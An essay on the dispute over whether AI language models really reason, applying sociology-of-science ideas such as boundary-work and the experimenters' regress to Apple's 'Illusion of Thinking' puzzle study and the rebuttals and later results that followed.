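# How Disputes over Whether AI Systems Really Reason Shape Safety Policy

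## What the dispute is about and how sociologists study such disputes

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer questions, write software and work through mathematics in fluent prose, but the people who study them disagree about whether they reason or only appear to. The disagreement is partly scientific and partly philosophical. It matters in practice because legislators, budget officials and risk assessors have to act on some view of what the systems can do, usually one taken from experts or companies that have already chosen a side. Sociologists of science have studied similar disputes for half a century, in fields from Victorian physics to gravitational-wave astronomy. Their work is more useful for explaining how a verdict such as "it doesn't really reason" gains authority than for judging whether it is correct.

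### Three questions in one

Most of the systems in dispute are language models. A language model takes text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and computes the probability of each possible next token. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) gives the example of "The first person to walk on the Moon was", which a model will most likely continue with "Neil Armstrong". *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes how developers set a model's internal numbers by training it on an enormous body of text, adjust those numbers using sample answers and human preferences, and then build the model into a product that may add search, memory or other software. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers.

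Someone who asks whether an AI model "really reasons" may be asking whether it gets right answers on new problems, whether its internal process counts as reasoning, or whether the steps it writes down accurately describe that process. People often answer one of these questions and assume they have answered all three.

Getting right answers is a matter of capability, meaning what an AI system can do under stated conditions, whatever process it uses. An examiner can set a problem and check the result, and a computer can check a formal proof without any theory of how the prover works. It is harder to make sure that the problem tests what it seems to test. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe a benchmark that asked which of two statements fitted a short argument. A language model called BERT scored close to humans. A research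 group then noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to give the answer away. When the group altered the data to remove this cue, BERT's score fell to roughly what guessing would produce. BERT dates from 2018, so this result is not evidence about the models of 2026, which Lin credits with substantial competence at tasks. Changing the surface of a problem while keeping its substance, and checking whether the score holds, is still a sound method.

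Whether the process should be called reasoning is a different kind of question. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that standard definitions of reasoning do not fit the computations of a transformer, the network design on which these models run. The paper describes a language model as an implicit Markov kernel, a rule that assigns to each present state (here, the text so far) a set of probabilities for what comes next. Even a perfect test score would not refute this argument. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) objects to treating thought as something a machine either has at a human level or lacks entirely. Its example is Apple's conclusion that models do not think because they failed logic puzzles. The paper points out that cognitive capacities lie on a continuum and vary even among people. Shanahan holds that asking whether a thing "really" has some property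 means asking whether we would still want to use the word once we knew more about the thing. If that is right, experiments alone cannot settle the question, because the answer is partly a decision about vocabulary.

The written steps raise another problem because readers naturally take them for a record of how the model reached its answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) reports an experiment in which 80 people tried to identify which steps in a chain of thought depended on which. They were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Even where substantial majorities agreed on an answer, accuracy was only 40%. The experiment shows that people could not recover the dependencies from the text, but leaves open whether some better method could.

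Any combination of these answers is possible. A model may solve a new problem by a process that no psychologist would call reasoning and leave a written account that misleads everyone who reads it. For a government trying to judge danger, capability usually matters most, because a program that can find a flaw in a bank's software can do so whether or not philosophers would say it thinks. The written steps matter when a developer or regulator plans to supervise a model by reading them. The name for the process matters mainly because people draw inferences from it, many of them poor.

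### A divided field and a slippery word

The dispute is older than the current systems, but experts have only recently become evenly divided. According to Mitchell and Krakauer, AI researchers until recently generally agreed that their programs did not understand data in the way people do. Large language models ended that agreement. One camp came to hold that the networks truly understand language and can reason in a general way, if not yet at a human level. The other held that training on text alone teaches the form of language without its meaning. Believers accused doubters of "AI denialism", and doubters said believers had fallen for the Eliza effect, named after a simple 1960s chatbot whose users credited it with understanding.

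*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds language software, in May and June 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT. The survey asked whether some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Mitchell and Krakauer report that 51% agreed and 49% disagreed.

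The figure has become a standard illustration of the divide, but it needs careful reading. Mitchell and Krakauer report 480 respondents. That many people completed the survey, but Michael and colleagues' published results cover only the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues in the preceding three years, about 5% of the researchers who met that criterion. Respondents chose among four levels of agreement with no neutral option, so even a slight leaning counted as agreement or disagreement, although respondents could instead call the question ill-posed. The item was also about whether a model could understand in principle, so it doesn't measure views on reasoning or on what models did in 2022.

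Three years later Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed 303 researchers in language processing, machine learning, cognitive science and neighbouring fields. The three criteria of intelligence on which they agreed most were reasoning, generalization and adaptability. Only 29% regarded current language systems as intelligent. The two surveys differed in both question and respondents, so their results do not establish a trend. The 16.2% who saw building intelligent systems as a research goal were more likely to think the existing ones intelligent. That goal may have influenced their judgement, or the reverse, but a survey of this kind cannot show which.

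Some of the disagreement comes from the word "reasoning" itself. In his 1976 essay "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that programmers would name a procedure UNDERSTAND or GOAL and then credit the program with understanding or having goals. He called such names wishful mnemonics. He suggested renaming the procedure something like G0034 and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it understood anything.

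LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) make a recent version of this complaint in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*. Polysemy means that one word has several related senses, and they call it strategic when speakers benefit from using two senses at once. "Reasoning" is one of their main examples. Jason Wei and colleagues, whose work popularised chain-of-thought prompting, used the term for producing intermediate text before an answer, and expressly left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'". Yet their paper's title states that the technique elicits reasoning, with no quotation marks around the word. Later technical reports, including those for OpenAI's GPT-4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, presented chain of thought as a source of better "reasoning capabilities", which LaCroix and colleagues take to mean better scores on standard benchmarks. Readers outside the field understand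 the word in its everyday sense, but if someone objects, the developer can claim to have meant the technical one. LaCroix and colleagues call this glosslighting. Their definition does not require that anyone intend to deceive, only that the effect be foreseeable and that institutions reward it.

Their analysis is philosophical, so it shows how the vocabulary could mislead officials but does not measure how many it has misled. It also leaves out the opposite mistake, in which a critic shows that a model does not reason in some strict sense and the audience concludes that it cannot do the task. Lin collects slogans that express this inference, including "just autocomplete" and "stochastic parrots", and observes that several began as limited analogies before people used them as complete accounts. As of April 2026, a similar judgment appeared in the AI policies of the publisher SAGE and the Association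 for Psychological Science, which described these systems as "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin objects that the phrase treats creative and critical thinking as all-or-nothing properties, and argues that editors would do better to ask how reliably a given system performs a given task.

### Boundary-work

Philosophers spent much of the twentieth century looking for the feature that separates science from everything else. Karl Popper proposed that a scientific theory must be one that evidence could refute. Others proposed different tests, but no test won general acceptance. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn suggested studying how scientists draw the line in practice and what they gain by it, since school administrators, funding agencies and journal editors already separate science from non-science every day. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*,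 Gieryn (1983) defined boundary-work as scientists attributing selected characteristics to science, including its methods, practitioners and values, to build a social boundary that marks some other activity as non-science. He identified three purposes it serves and gave a historical case for each.

John Tyndall, a physicist who gave public lectures at the Royal Institution in London, wanted to expand the authority of science at a time when British scientists had few posts and little money. The Church controlled education and claimed a say in explaining nature, so when he compared science with religion, he described science as empirical, sceptical and useful. He even encouraged an experiment, never carried out, in which the nation would pray for the patients of one hospital and investigators would compare death rates before and after. Engineers were also rivals, because many Britons credited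 them, rather than scientists, with the Industrial Revolution. When he compared science with engineering, Tyndall described science as theoretical, systematic and worth pursuing for its own sake. He said that brewers, for example, had learned the conditions of success but not the reasons for it. His two descriptions of science were inconsistent, but each suited the rival he was addressing. Gieryn cautiously concludes that the campaign seems to have helped. By 1914, public spending on civil research had reached an unprecedented £2 million.

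Scientists can also use boundary-work to expel rivals from within science. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, George Combe and other phrenologists taught that bumps on the skull revealed a person's character, and until about 1820 they had a popular reputation as scientists. The city's anatomists and their allies replied that Combe had religious and political ambitions, that his theories were too vague to test, and that he appealed to popular opinion instead of to experts. The philosopher William Hamilton tested Combe's claim that the cerebellum is larger in men than in women and found the opposite. Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one, and Hamilton dismissed it altogether on those grounds. Combe failed to get the university's chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused him a phrenological section. Physiological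 psychologists later adopted some phrenological ideas but did not admit the phrenologists to their field.

The remaining purpose Gieryn identifies is protecting scientists' autonomy. His example is the closest to present AI policy because the scientists in it were responding to a proposed government control. In 1982, officials in the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet military was exploiting American research, and the Department of Defense had just blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optical engineering meeting in San Diego. In its report, a National Academy of Sciences panel separated basic research in universities from its technological applications, attributed the harmful leaks almost entirely to the applications, and concluded that the great majority of scientific communication should stay free. But the panel blurred this separation when it wanted to remind legislators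 why research deserved money, stressing how much technology depends on basic science.

Gieryn does not accuse any of these people of bad faith. Science is both pure and applied, both theoretical and empirical, and because those tensions are real, people can choose among honest descriptions of it according to their interests. Similarly, it is accurate to say that a language model predicts the next token, and it can also be accurate to say that it solves hard problems. A speaker who mentions only one of these is still being truthful, but has chosen where to draw a boundary. Gieryn expected the idea of boundary-work to apply beyond science, to physicians, artists and the borders between disciplines, and his later book, *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, includes chapters on cold fusion and on the US Congress. Here the term covers any effort to draw a line between real science, expertise or ability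 and its imitation, in ways that give or deny authority. Gieryn did not extend it to a machine's abilities, but doing so seems fair because the authority at stake still belongs to people. Whoever decides what counts as real reasoning also has a claim to advise on which dangers the law should address.

Researchers have begun to apply the idea to AI hype. *Towards a Socioeconomics of Hype* (2026) draws on interviews with 37 entrepreneurs, engineers, technologists and investors in New York. The interviewees set their work apart from that of the "hype-beasts" of San Francisco, while relying on and profiting from the same visions of what AI would transform. The distinction made the local industry look legitimate and gave its members a moral vocabulary for taking and investing money. The sample is small and limited to one city, and interviews record how people present themselves. Still, the finding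 suggests that criticizing other people's hype can be a way to promote one's own work.

### The experimenters' regress

Arguments about ability sometimes last a surprisingly long time despite experiments meant to settle them. In 1972, the sociologist Harry Collins began fieldwork among physicists searching for gravitational waves, and he has followed them ever since. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2018) looks back on the problem he found there and named the experimenters' regress.

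Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts faint disturbances called gravitational waves. Joseph Weber, of the University of Maryland, tried to detect them with large aluminium bars fitted with crystals that turned vibrations into an electrical signal, and in 1969 he announced that he had succeeded. The rate he reported was about a thousand times what calculations from Einstein's theory allowed, according to *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, by the historian and philosopher of physics Franklin (2010). Six other experiments looked for the waves and found none.

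A null result could mean either that there were no such waves or that the second experiment was a poor one. Physicists needed a good detector to find out whether waves were arriving, but they could tell that a detector was good only if it gave the right result, and the right result depended on whether waves were arriving. Collins argues that running an experiment is a skill, and that the only direct measure of whether a skill has been properly carried out is success, which was what the physicists disputed. *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's course handout on Collins's book *Changing Order*, notes that Weber criticised all six of the failed replications and that some of Weber's own critics found fault with five of them. Physicists told Collins that they also went by an experimenter's reputation, personality, university and even nationality. Feiten fairly objects that the use of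 such grounds does not by itself prove that scientific ones were missing.

Most physicists considered the matter closed around 1975. Collins attributes this to the physicist Richard Garwin, who published the first unambivalent negative statement. Others who had hedged their own null results then became equally blunt. Franklin gives much more credit to the evidence. Weber's critics exchanged data and computer programs, and they still saw nothing when they ran his preferred analysis on their own recordings. They also fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and picked them up, which Weber's method of analysis could not do. Weber had also admitted a programming error that created false coincidences, and had reported coincidences between two detectors whose data came from times four hours apart. Collins replies that the calibration argument works only if everyone accepts the artificial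 pulse as a fair stand-in for a gravitational wave, and that Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept it. He also denies ever calling the critics irrational.

*Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) looks for common ground and treats the dispute as both social and evidential, since experiment alone may not have ended it, but physicists had good reasons to trust some people over others. That reading seems the most defensible, because Franklin's list is hard to explain away, but somebody still had to persuade the field that the list was enough. In September 2015, far more sensitive instruments, with arms four kilometres long, detected a gravitational wave, and mainstream physicists accepted the result.

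Tests of machine reasoning can fall into the same circle. Defenders of a model can blame the test if it fails, and doubters can suspect a shortcut if it passes. Mitchell and Krakauer raise the possibility that any assessment of a very large model will contain statistical patterns that allow near-perfect scores without humanlike understanding. Taken strictly, that would mean no score could count in the model's favour, because we could interpret the score only by relying on a prior view of what the model is. This circularity is most serious in disputes about the process by which a model reaches its answers. It is much less serious in disputes about capability, because a new problem with a checkable answer provides a standard of success that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the model.

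### Who wins and who is right

The main objection to this sociology is that it describes who wins authority and not who is right. Gieryn's account of how the anatomists shut out phrenology would read much the same if bumps on the skull really had measured character. Collins leaves out the question of who is right deliberately. Under what he calls methodological relativism, an analyst may not explain scientists' belief in something by saying that it is true, because an analyst who can say that will stop asking how they came to believe it. This is a reasonable rule for a sociologist, but a regulator can't adopt it, because a false judgement that some technology is impossible, or imminent, does harm however it came to prevail.

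Each of the cases below therefore needs two inquiries. The first covers who made the claim, what they gained or protected by making it, and whether it changed a policy or only justified one. The second compares the claim with later evidence. A company that profits from its model's strength may still describe that strength accurately, and a disinterested professor may be wrong, so the first inquiry cannot settle the second. Later evidence is also an imperfect test, because a forecast can be reasonable on the evidence of its day and still fail, and a claim that a machine does not "really" think may be too vague for any later event to contradict.

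### The Collingridge dilemma

Lawmakers often have to act before later evidence arrives. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can still change it cheaply, but its effects are hard to foresee. By the time the effects are clear, firms have invested in it, people have built habits and other systems around it, and change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission in the early years of motoring, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

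This is the basic problem of regulatory timing, which concerns whether a rule is made before or after the capability it covers arrives. The early half of the dilemma is unusually bad for AI because experts disagree about what the systems can do now as well as about what will follow. People then tend to treat a judgment about whether AI reasons as a forecast of what it will be able to do. An official who believes that the machines only imitate thought will probably suppose that dangerous abilities are far off and that waiting carries little risk. One who believes that they reason as people do may want rules at once, or may want to remove rules that hold back a valuable industry. None of these conclusions follows from the judgment alone, because a system that only imitates reasoning can still get the right answers, and people can use those answers in the same ways.

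Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse, keeping options open, and watching for signs of error, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. For AI, watching for error requires somebody to keep measuring what the systems can do, including in years when most people think they can't do much.

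## Apple's "Illusion of Thinking" and the argument over its tests

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published an experiment that many readers took as proof that reasoning models do not reason. Within days, others replied that the experiment was faulty. This dispute is easier to judge than most because anyone can check the puzzles used in the experiment, and because AI systems have since improved enough to settle some of the claims on each side.

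### Four puzzles and a collapse

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) avoided the usual mathematics tests because models may have seen the questions during training. People did better on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, than on the 2024 one, but the models did worse, as one would expect if the older questions had leaked into the models' training data. The researchers instead chose four puzzles that they could enlarge one piece at a time, and wrote simulators to check every move.

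In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Checker Jumping starts with red checkers on one side of a gap and blue ones on the other, and the colours must swap places by sliding and jumping without moving backwards. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top block of a stack.

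The researchers mainly compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 against its V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings and a smaller model derived from R1. They allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per answer and collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size. An answer with a single wrong move counted as a failure.

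The results differed across three ranges of difficulty. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. R1, for instance, solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time and never solved the nine-disk puzzle.

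The models' failure on long problems was less surprising than the change in their chains of thought, which lengthened as the puzzles grew but began to shorten close to the size at which accuracy collapsed, although most of the token allowance remained. When the researchers put a complete recursive procedure for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out, accuracy still collapsed at about the same point. Performance was also uneven in a way that solution length could not explain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its thinking mode, nearly always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, and usually went wrong by the fourth move.

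Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds", and suggested that current methods may be hitting fundamental barriers. They also acknowledged that puzzles test only a narrow part of reasoning. Mirzadeh was blunter in a message to Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of language models. He judged from the models' written thoughts that "their process is not logical and intelligent", as Marcus reported in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*. Most of the experiment, however, measured the models' capability rather than their process.

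The Checker Jumping test is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers gave models a method for solving that puzzle to show that their earlier result was not peculiar to the Tower of Hanoi. But the method is a search that tries every legal move and backs up when stuck. Following it still means exploring many dead ends, so a failure on that puzzle does not show that a model cannot carry out a known solution.

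### How long is the answer?

The best-known reply is Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Alex Lawsen, who worked on AI governance at the funder Open Philanthropy, produced it with Anthropic's Claude Opus, which drafted most of the text. Its main objection was that the models Apple tested had reached their output limits.

To move n disks, the solver has to move the upper n − 1 disks out of the way, move the largest, and then move the n − 1 disks back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1. Since one disk takes one move, M(n) = 2^n − 1, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Lawsen estimated that a model needs about 10 tokens to write one move, which gives the following output lengths.

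| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Share of a 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

No model in the study could have written out the answer for 15 disks, which would take more than three times as many tokens as the higher of the two limits Lawsen considered, 100,000. The original experiment still included puzzles of that size. At 12 disks the list of moves fits, with about 23,000 tokens left for everything else. At eight disks, where the models were already failing, the list uses very little of the limit.

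So the token limit cannot explain the collapse, and Lawsen concedes in the corrected version of the reply that the collapse comes "well before these theoretical limits". The first version had seemed to explain it perfectly because it assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves so far at every step. The total would then grow with the square of the number of moves and reach 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks. After commenters pointed out that the models don't do this, Lawsen changed the arithmetic but kept the conclusion. The corrected version proposes that the models stop early because they misjudge how many tokens they can use.

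Lawrence Chan, of the AI evaluation group METR, reran part of the experiment for *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025). At nine disks or more, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would state that the full list of moves was too long to work out by hand, give the correct general method, and then print a wrong list without any working. This is some evidence that the models' effort fell for a more ordinary reason than a "fundamental" limit on thinking. Chan criticized the researchers for relying on statistics without reading enough of what the models wrote. He was also unsurprised that supplying the method made no difference, because the models already knew it.

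This still leaves the failures at seven and eight disks unexplained. Marcus, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, granted that the length objection was clever and that the Apple group should have addressed it, but pointed out that the 255 moves needed for eight disks are well within every model's limit. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the towers of more than 12 disks and added that the first wrong move in an eight-disk puzzle typically came around the 40th or 50th move, long before the model could run out of space. They also found that R1 still collapsed at eight disks when they turned off the random element in its choice of words.

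Later experiments mostly supported Apple's researchers on this point. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a Tower of Hanoi test with a 30,000-token limit in which no answer was cut off, and concludes that length was not the main constraint. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the puzzle in instalments, asking each time for only the next few moves from the current position. Success still dropped off at around eight disks. When two copies of the model tried to solve it in conversation, they struggled from four disks upwards and often moved the same disks back and forth endlessly. Both Gemini results come from a single model and ten attempts at each puzzle size, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the models could solve the puzzle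 and merely lacked space to write out the solution.

### River crossings with no solution

Lawsen's more embarrassing charge was that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible. Under the puzzle's rules, a two-person boat can get at most three pairs across, a three-person boat at most five, and a four-person boat any number. Shojaee and colleagues reported using a three-person boat for all the larger puzzles, including some with more than five pairs. A model that correctly recognised those puzzles as impossible would have received a zero, the same score as one that made a mistake.

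In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues leave out the crossings with six or more pairs. They write that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at that size because a boat for four becomes optimal, which understates the problem, since those crossings were unsolvable as tested. They maintain that their main finding survives because most of the models' failures began at three pairs, a puzzle that does have a solution. The numbers support them, since the flaw invalidates the results for six or more pairs but does not explain the earlier failures.

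Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test using only solvable crossings, again with ten attempts at each. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across with a boat for four, but had far more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, so 100 pairs need 197 crossings but the same simple pattern repeats throughout. With three seats and five pairs, few legal moves lead toward a solution. Shojaee and colleagues had measured complexity within each puzzle by the number of pieces, which was a poor guide to difficulty here.

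However, an informal check by Chan lends some support to the Apple paper. The three-pair puzzle has long been known as "missionaries and cannibals" or "jealous husbands", and models seemed to do much better when he used one of those names instead of actors and agents. Sometimes they gave the right answer even though their chain of thought had not arrived at it, which suggests that they had memorized a published solution. Chan put this in a footnote as the best case he could make for the paper, but it bears more directly on how the models reach their answers than most of the formal results do.

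### Planning and execution

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, proposed a way to reconcile the two sides by separating planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). The models in the Apple study followed the right plan for dozens of moves before making an error, so Sinha and colleagues attributed the failure to execution rather than planning.

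Such slips can make success rates fall sharply as tasks get longer. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the attempt, its chance of completing t steps is p^t. It has an even chance of success at ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is about 69 for a model that is 99% accurate and about 693 for one that is 99.9% accurate. In the Tower of Hanoi, a model that makes 99.73% of its moves correctly would solve six disks 84% of the time, eight disks half the time and ten disks 6% of the time. On a graph this would look like a collapse, even though the model's accuracy on each move stays the same. R1's results fit this pattern reasonably well. At constant accuracy, its 18.2% success rate at eight disks implies about 3% at nine, which could easily mean no successes in some two dozen attempts.

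In practice error rates are not constant, as Sinha and colleagues showed with a simple task. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, named a word at every turn, and asked for a running total. Ordinary models were almost perfect on the first turn, but without written reasoning, even the best one tested fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Planting mistakes in the record of earlier turns made later mistakes more likely. Reasoning models did not show this effect, and they could carry out far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek's V3 could not manage four steps without written reasoning, while R1 managed over 100 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released two months after the Apple paper, managed over 2,100. The task supplied the plan, so these figures measure how many steps a model can carry out, not its ability to find a solution.

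Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, returned to the Tower of Hanoi and solved it with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used a separate call to a language model for every move, so that no call had to deal with a long history, and found that small models without reasoning training were good enough. At each move they sampled answers until one led every other by a set number of votes, and they discarded answers whose form suggested confusion. If each answer is right with probability p and the required lead is k, the right move wins with probability at least 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). If errors are independent, a model that is 99% accurate on each move has about a one-in-three chance of solving the whole puzzle with a lead of three votes, and about a 99% chance with a lead of four.

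Neither result cancels the Apple finding, because Meyerson and colleagues changed the system, not the model, and people had worked out how to split up the task. Meyerson and colleagues call whether the models are really "thinking" a philosophical question and don't try to answer it. But anyone who had concluded from the eight-disk failures that language models could not be made to run long procedures reliably was proved wrong within five months.

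### The quarrel over GSM-Symbolic

Several of the same Apple researchers had started a similar dispute in 2024. For a test called GSM-Symbolic, they took 100 school-level word problems from a public collection, GSM8K, and made 50 new versions of each by changing the names and numbers. They tested 25 models, found that accuracy fell on the new versions, and argued that the models lacked genuine logical reasoning. In *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, Marcus highlighted the claim that changing names could alter results by around 10%, and a further test in which irrelevant details caused the models to make mistakes. He wrote that there was "just no way" to build reliable agents on such a foundation.

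Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-examined the main result with 20 of those models, all openly available. They used a statistical model that accounts for the fact that some word problems are harder than others, and that 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. Only eight of the 20 models then showed a significant effect. They also found that the new versions contained systematically larger numbers than the originals, which the Apple group had denied. After they corrected for this, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight. There were just two models for which they could find no explanation other than reliance on patterns learned in training.

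This is a serious correction, but it does not rule out that rewording affects some models. If rewording made no difference to any model, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20, not eight, and a nonsignificant result does not show that there is no effect. Długosz and colleagues did not retest the irrelevant details, which had made the stronger impression on critics. Their models were also small and old by 2026, so the re-evaluation provides little evidence either way about current systems. It does show that the original study never established that language models cannot reason. At most, the study found that some models were fragile in different ways, and that in some of them the weakness was arithmetic.

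### Judging the test by its result

Both sides of the argument over the puzzles lost some of their evidence, but neither changed its mind. Lawsen gave up the calculation that had matched the collapse in the models' accuracy, but wrote that the "high-level conclusion remains unchanged". Shojaee and colleagues gave up the impossible river crossings and the tallest Tower of Hanoi puzzles, and said the same of their own core findings. Marcus accepted that larger models might solve the puzzles, but added that outsiders could never know whether the models had really improved or had been trained on those puzzles. Each side was judging the test by its result, a fairly pure case of the experimenters' regress.

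Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. He reported very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though with too few trials for proper statistics, and took this as evidence that the models understood the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues replied that a program is not evidence of understanding when the solution is widely available to copy. They compared the models to a student who wants to use software in an exam meant to test integration by hand. Chan answered that he too would make a mistake if he wrote out 1,023 moves, and would write a program instead. He asked why anyone should judge the model without the tools that ordinary chatbots already give it.

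Nobody disputed what the models had done, but people disagreed about what counts as part of the system being tested, which is as much a question of boundary-work as of science. The Apple result is a real limitation if the system is only the model and the text it generates, but the limitation disappears if the system includes the code interpreter. A scientist studying how networks generalise has good reason to exclude the tools, while someone who wants to know what a product can do has good reason to include them.

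The reception of Lawsen's reply shows how readily people judged a text by its conclusion. He had meant it as a joke. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that he had filled it with errors and found its success "kind of scary". *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral* (Kellogg, 2025) reports that Lawsen realised his mistake when a researcher told him that real conference submissions were often of about the same quality. Some readers took the reply for Anthropic's official answer because the listed first author was "C. Opus, Anthropic". RCR Wireless had to correct the attribution in its article *Anthropic fires back*. As late as November, Shin (2025), writing for a machine learning journal club in Texas, presented the reply as research by Anthropic staff, and apologised six days later. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, seized on the hoax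 as further support for the Apple result, but the reply's river-crossing objection was correct.

That objection also shows the limits of the regress. Both sides made concessions about the impossible crossings and the token counts, which a theorem and simple multiplication could settle. They had no similar way to decide whether a correct list of moves would have come from reasoning.

### The paper in the press and in politics

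The paper appeared just before Apple's annual developers' conference and drew attention far beyond the field. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues mention coverage in *The Guardian* and *The Wall Street Journal*. The venture capitalist Josh Wolfe wrote that Apple had "GaryMarcus'd" the reasoning ability of language models, and Marcus counted more than 150,000 readers for his first essay on the paper. *The Guardian* published an adaptation under a headline about billion-dollar AIs that break down over puzzles a child can do. Marcus opened it by saying that leading models may look smart but collapse when complexity rises. The paper's qualifications, such as the narrowness of the puzzles, received less attention.

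Other commentators thought the reaction excessive. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, said that people were "vastly" overstating the conclusions, according to Tech Brew's *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models*. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about using language models, thought much of the reaction was due to the paper's title. He said he cared whether the models were useful, not whether they would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Tech Brew also noted that Apple, unlike Google and OpenAI, had no flagship model to sell. That gave Apple a possible interest in a sceptical result, just as OpenAI has an interest in a favourable one, but it doesn't affect whether the simulators counted the moves correctly.

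In the same weeks, the US Senate was fighting over a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which it removed from a budget bill on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Marcus's newsletters and the reports in Tech Brew and The Decoder do not show that any lawmaker relied on the paper. They deal with AGI, investment and business use, and none of them mentions the moratorium. Opponents of state laws could have cited the paper to suggest that dangerous AI was far off, and supporters to suggest that companies were selling unreliable products, but the overlap in dates is not evidence that either side did. The paper's documented influence is on public opinion about the technology, which may or may not have reached politicians.

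### What the models did next

In July 2025, reasoning models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao then used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 problems in several branches of mathematics, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs in a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. AI systems have since settled other problems that had been open for decades.

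Olympiad problems are new each year but resemble earlier ones, so a skeptic could still suspect that the models had absorbed a stock of techniques. The unit distance result is harder to dismiss, because a model cannot have copied the answer to a question that nobody had answered. Marcus had quoted with approval a software engineer's remark that language models were "decent solvers of already solved problems". A reader who believed that in June 2025 would not have expected the unit distance result.

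Other sceptical forecasts have also held up poorly. Marcus had written that nobody would "solve physics" with systems that could not manage eight disks. Physics remains unsolved, but his remark assumed that failure on a child's puzzle rules out original work in a hard science, and that did not hold for the successors of those models. His statement that there was no way to build reliable agents looks much too strong now that, as Quanta Magazine reports, AI agents have transformed software engineering since the autumn of 2025. The Apple group's more careful suggestion of "fundamental barriers" is also much less convincing now as a forecast of what the models could achieve.

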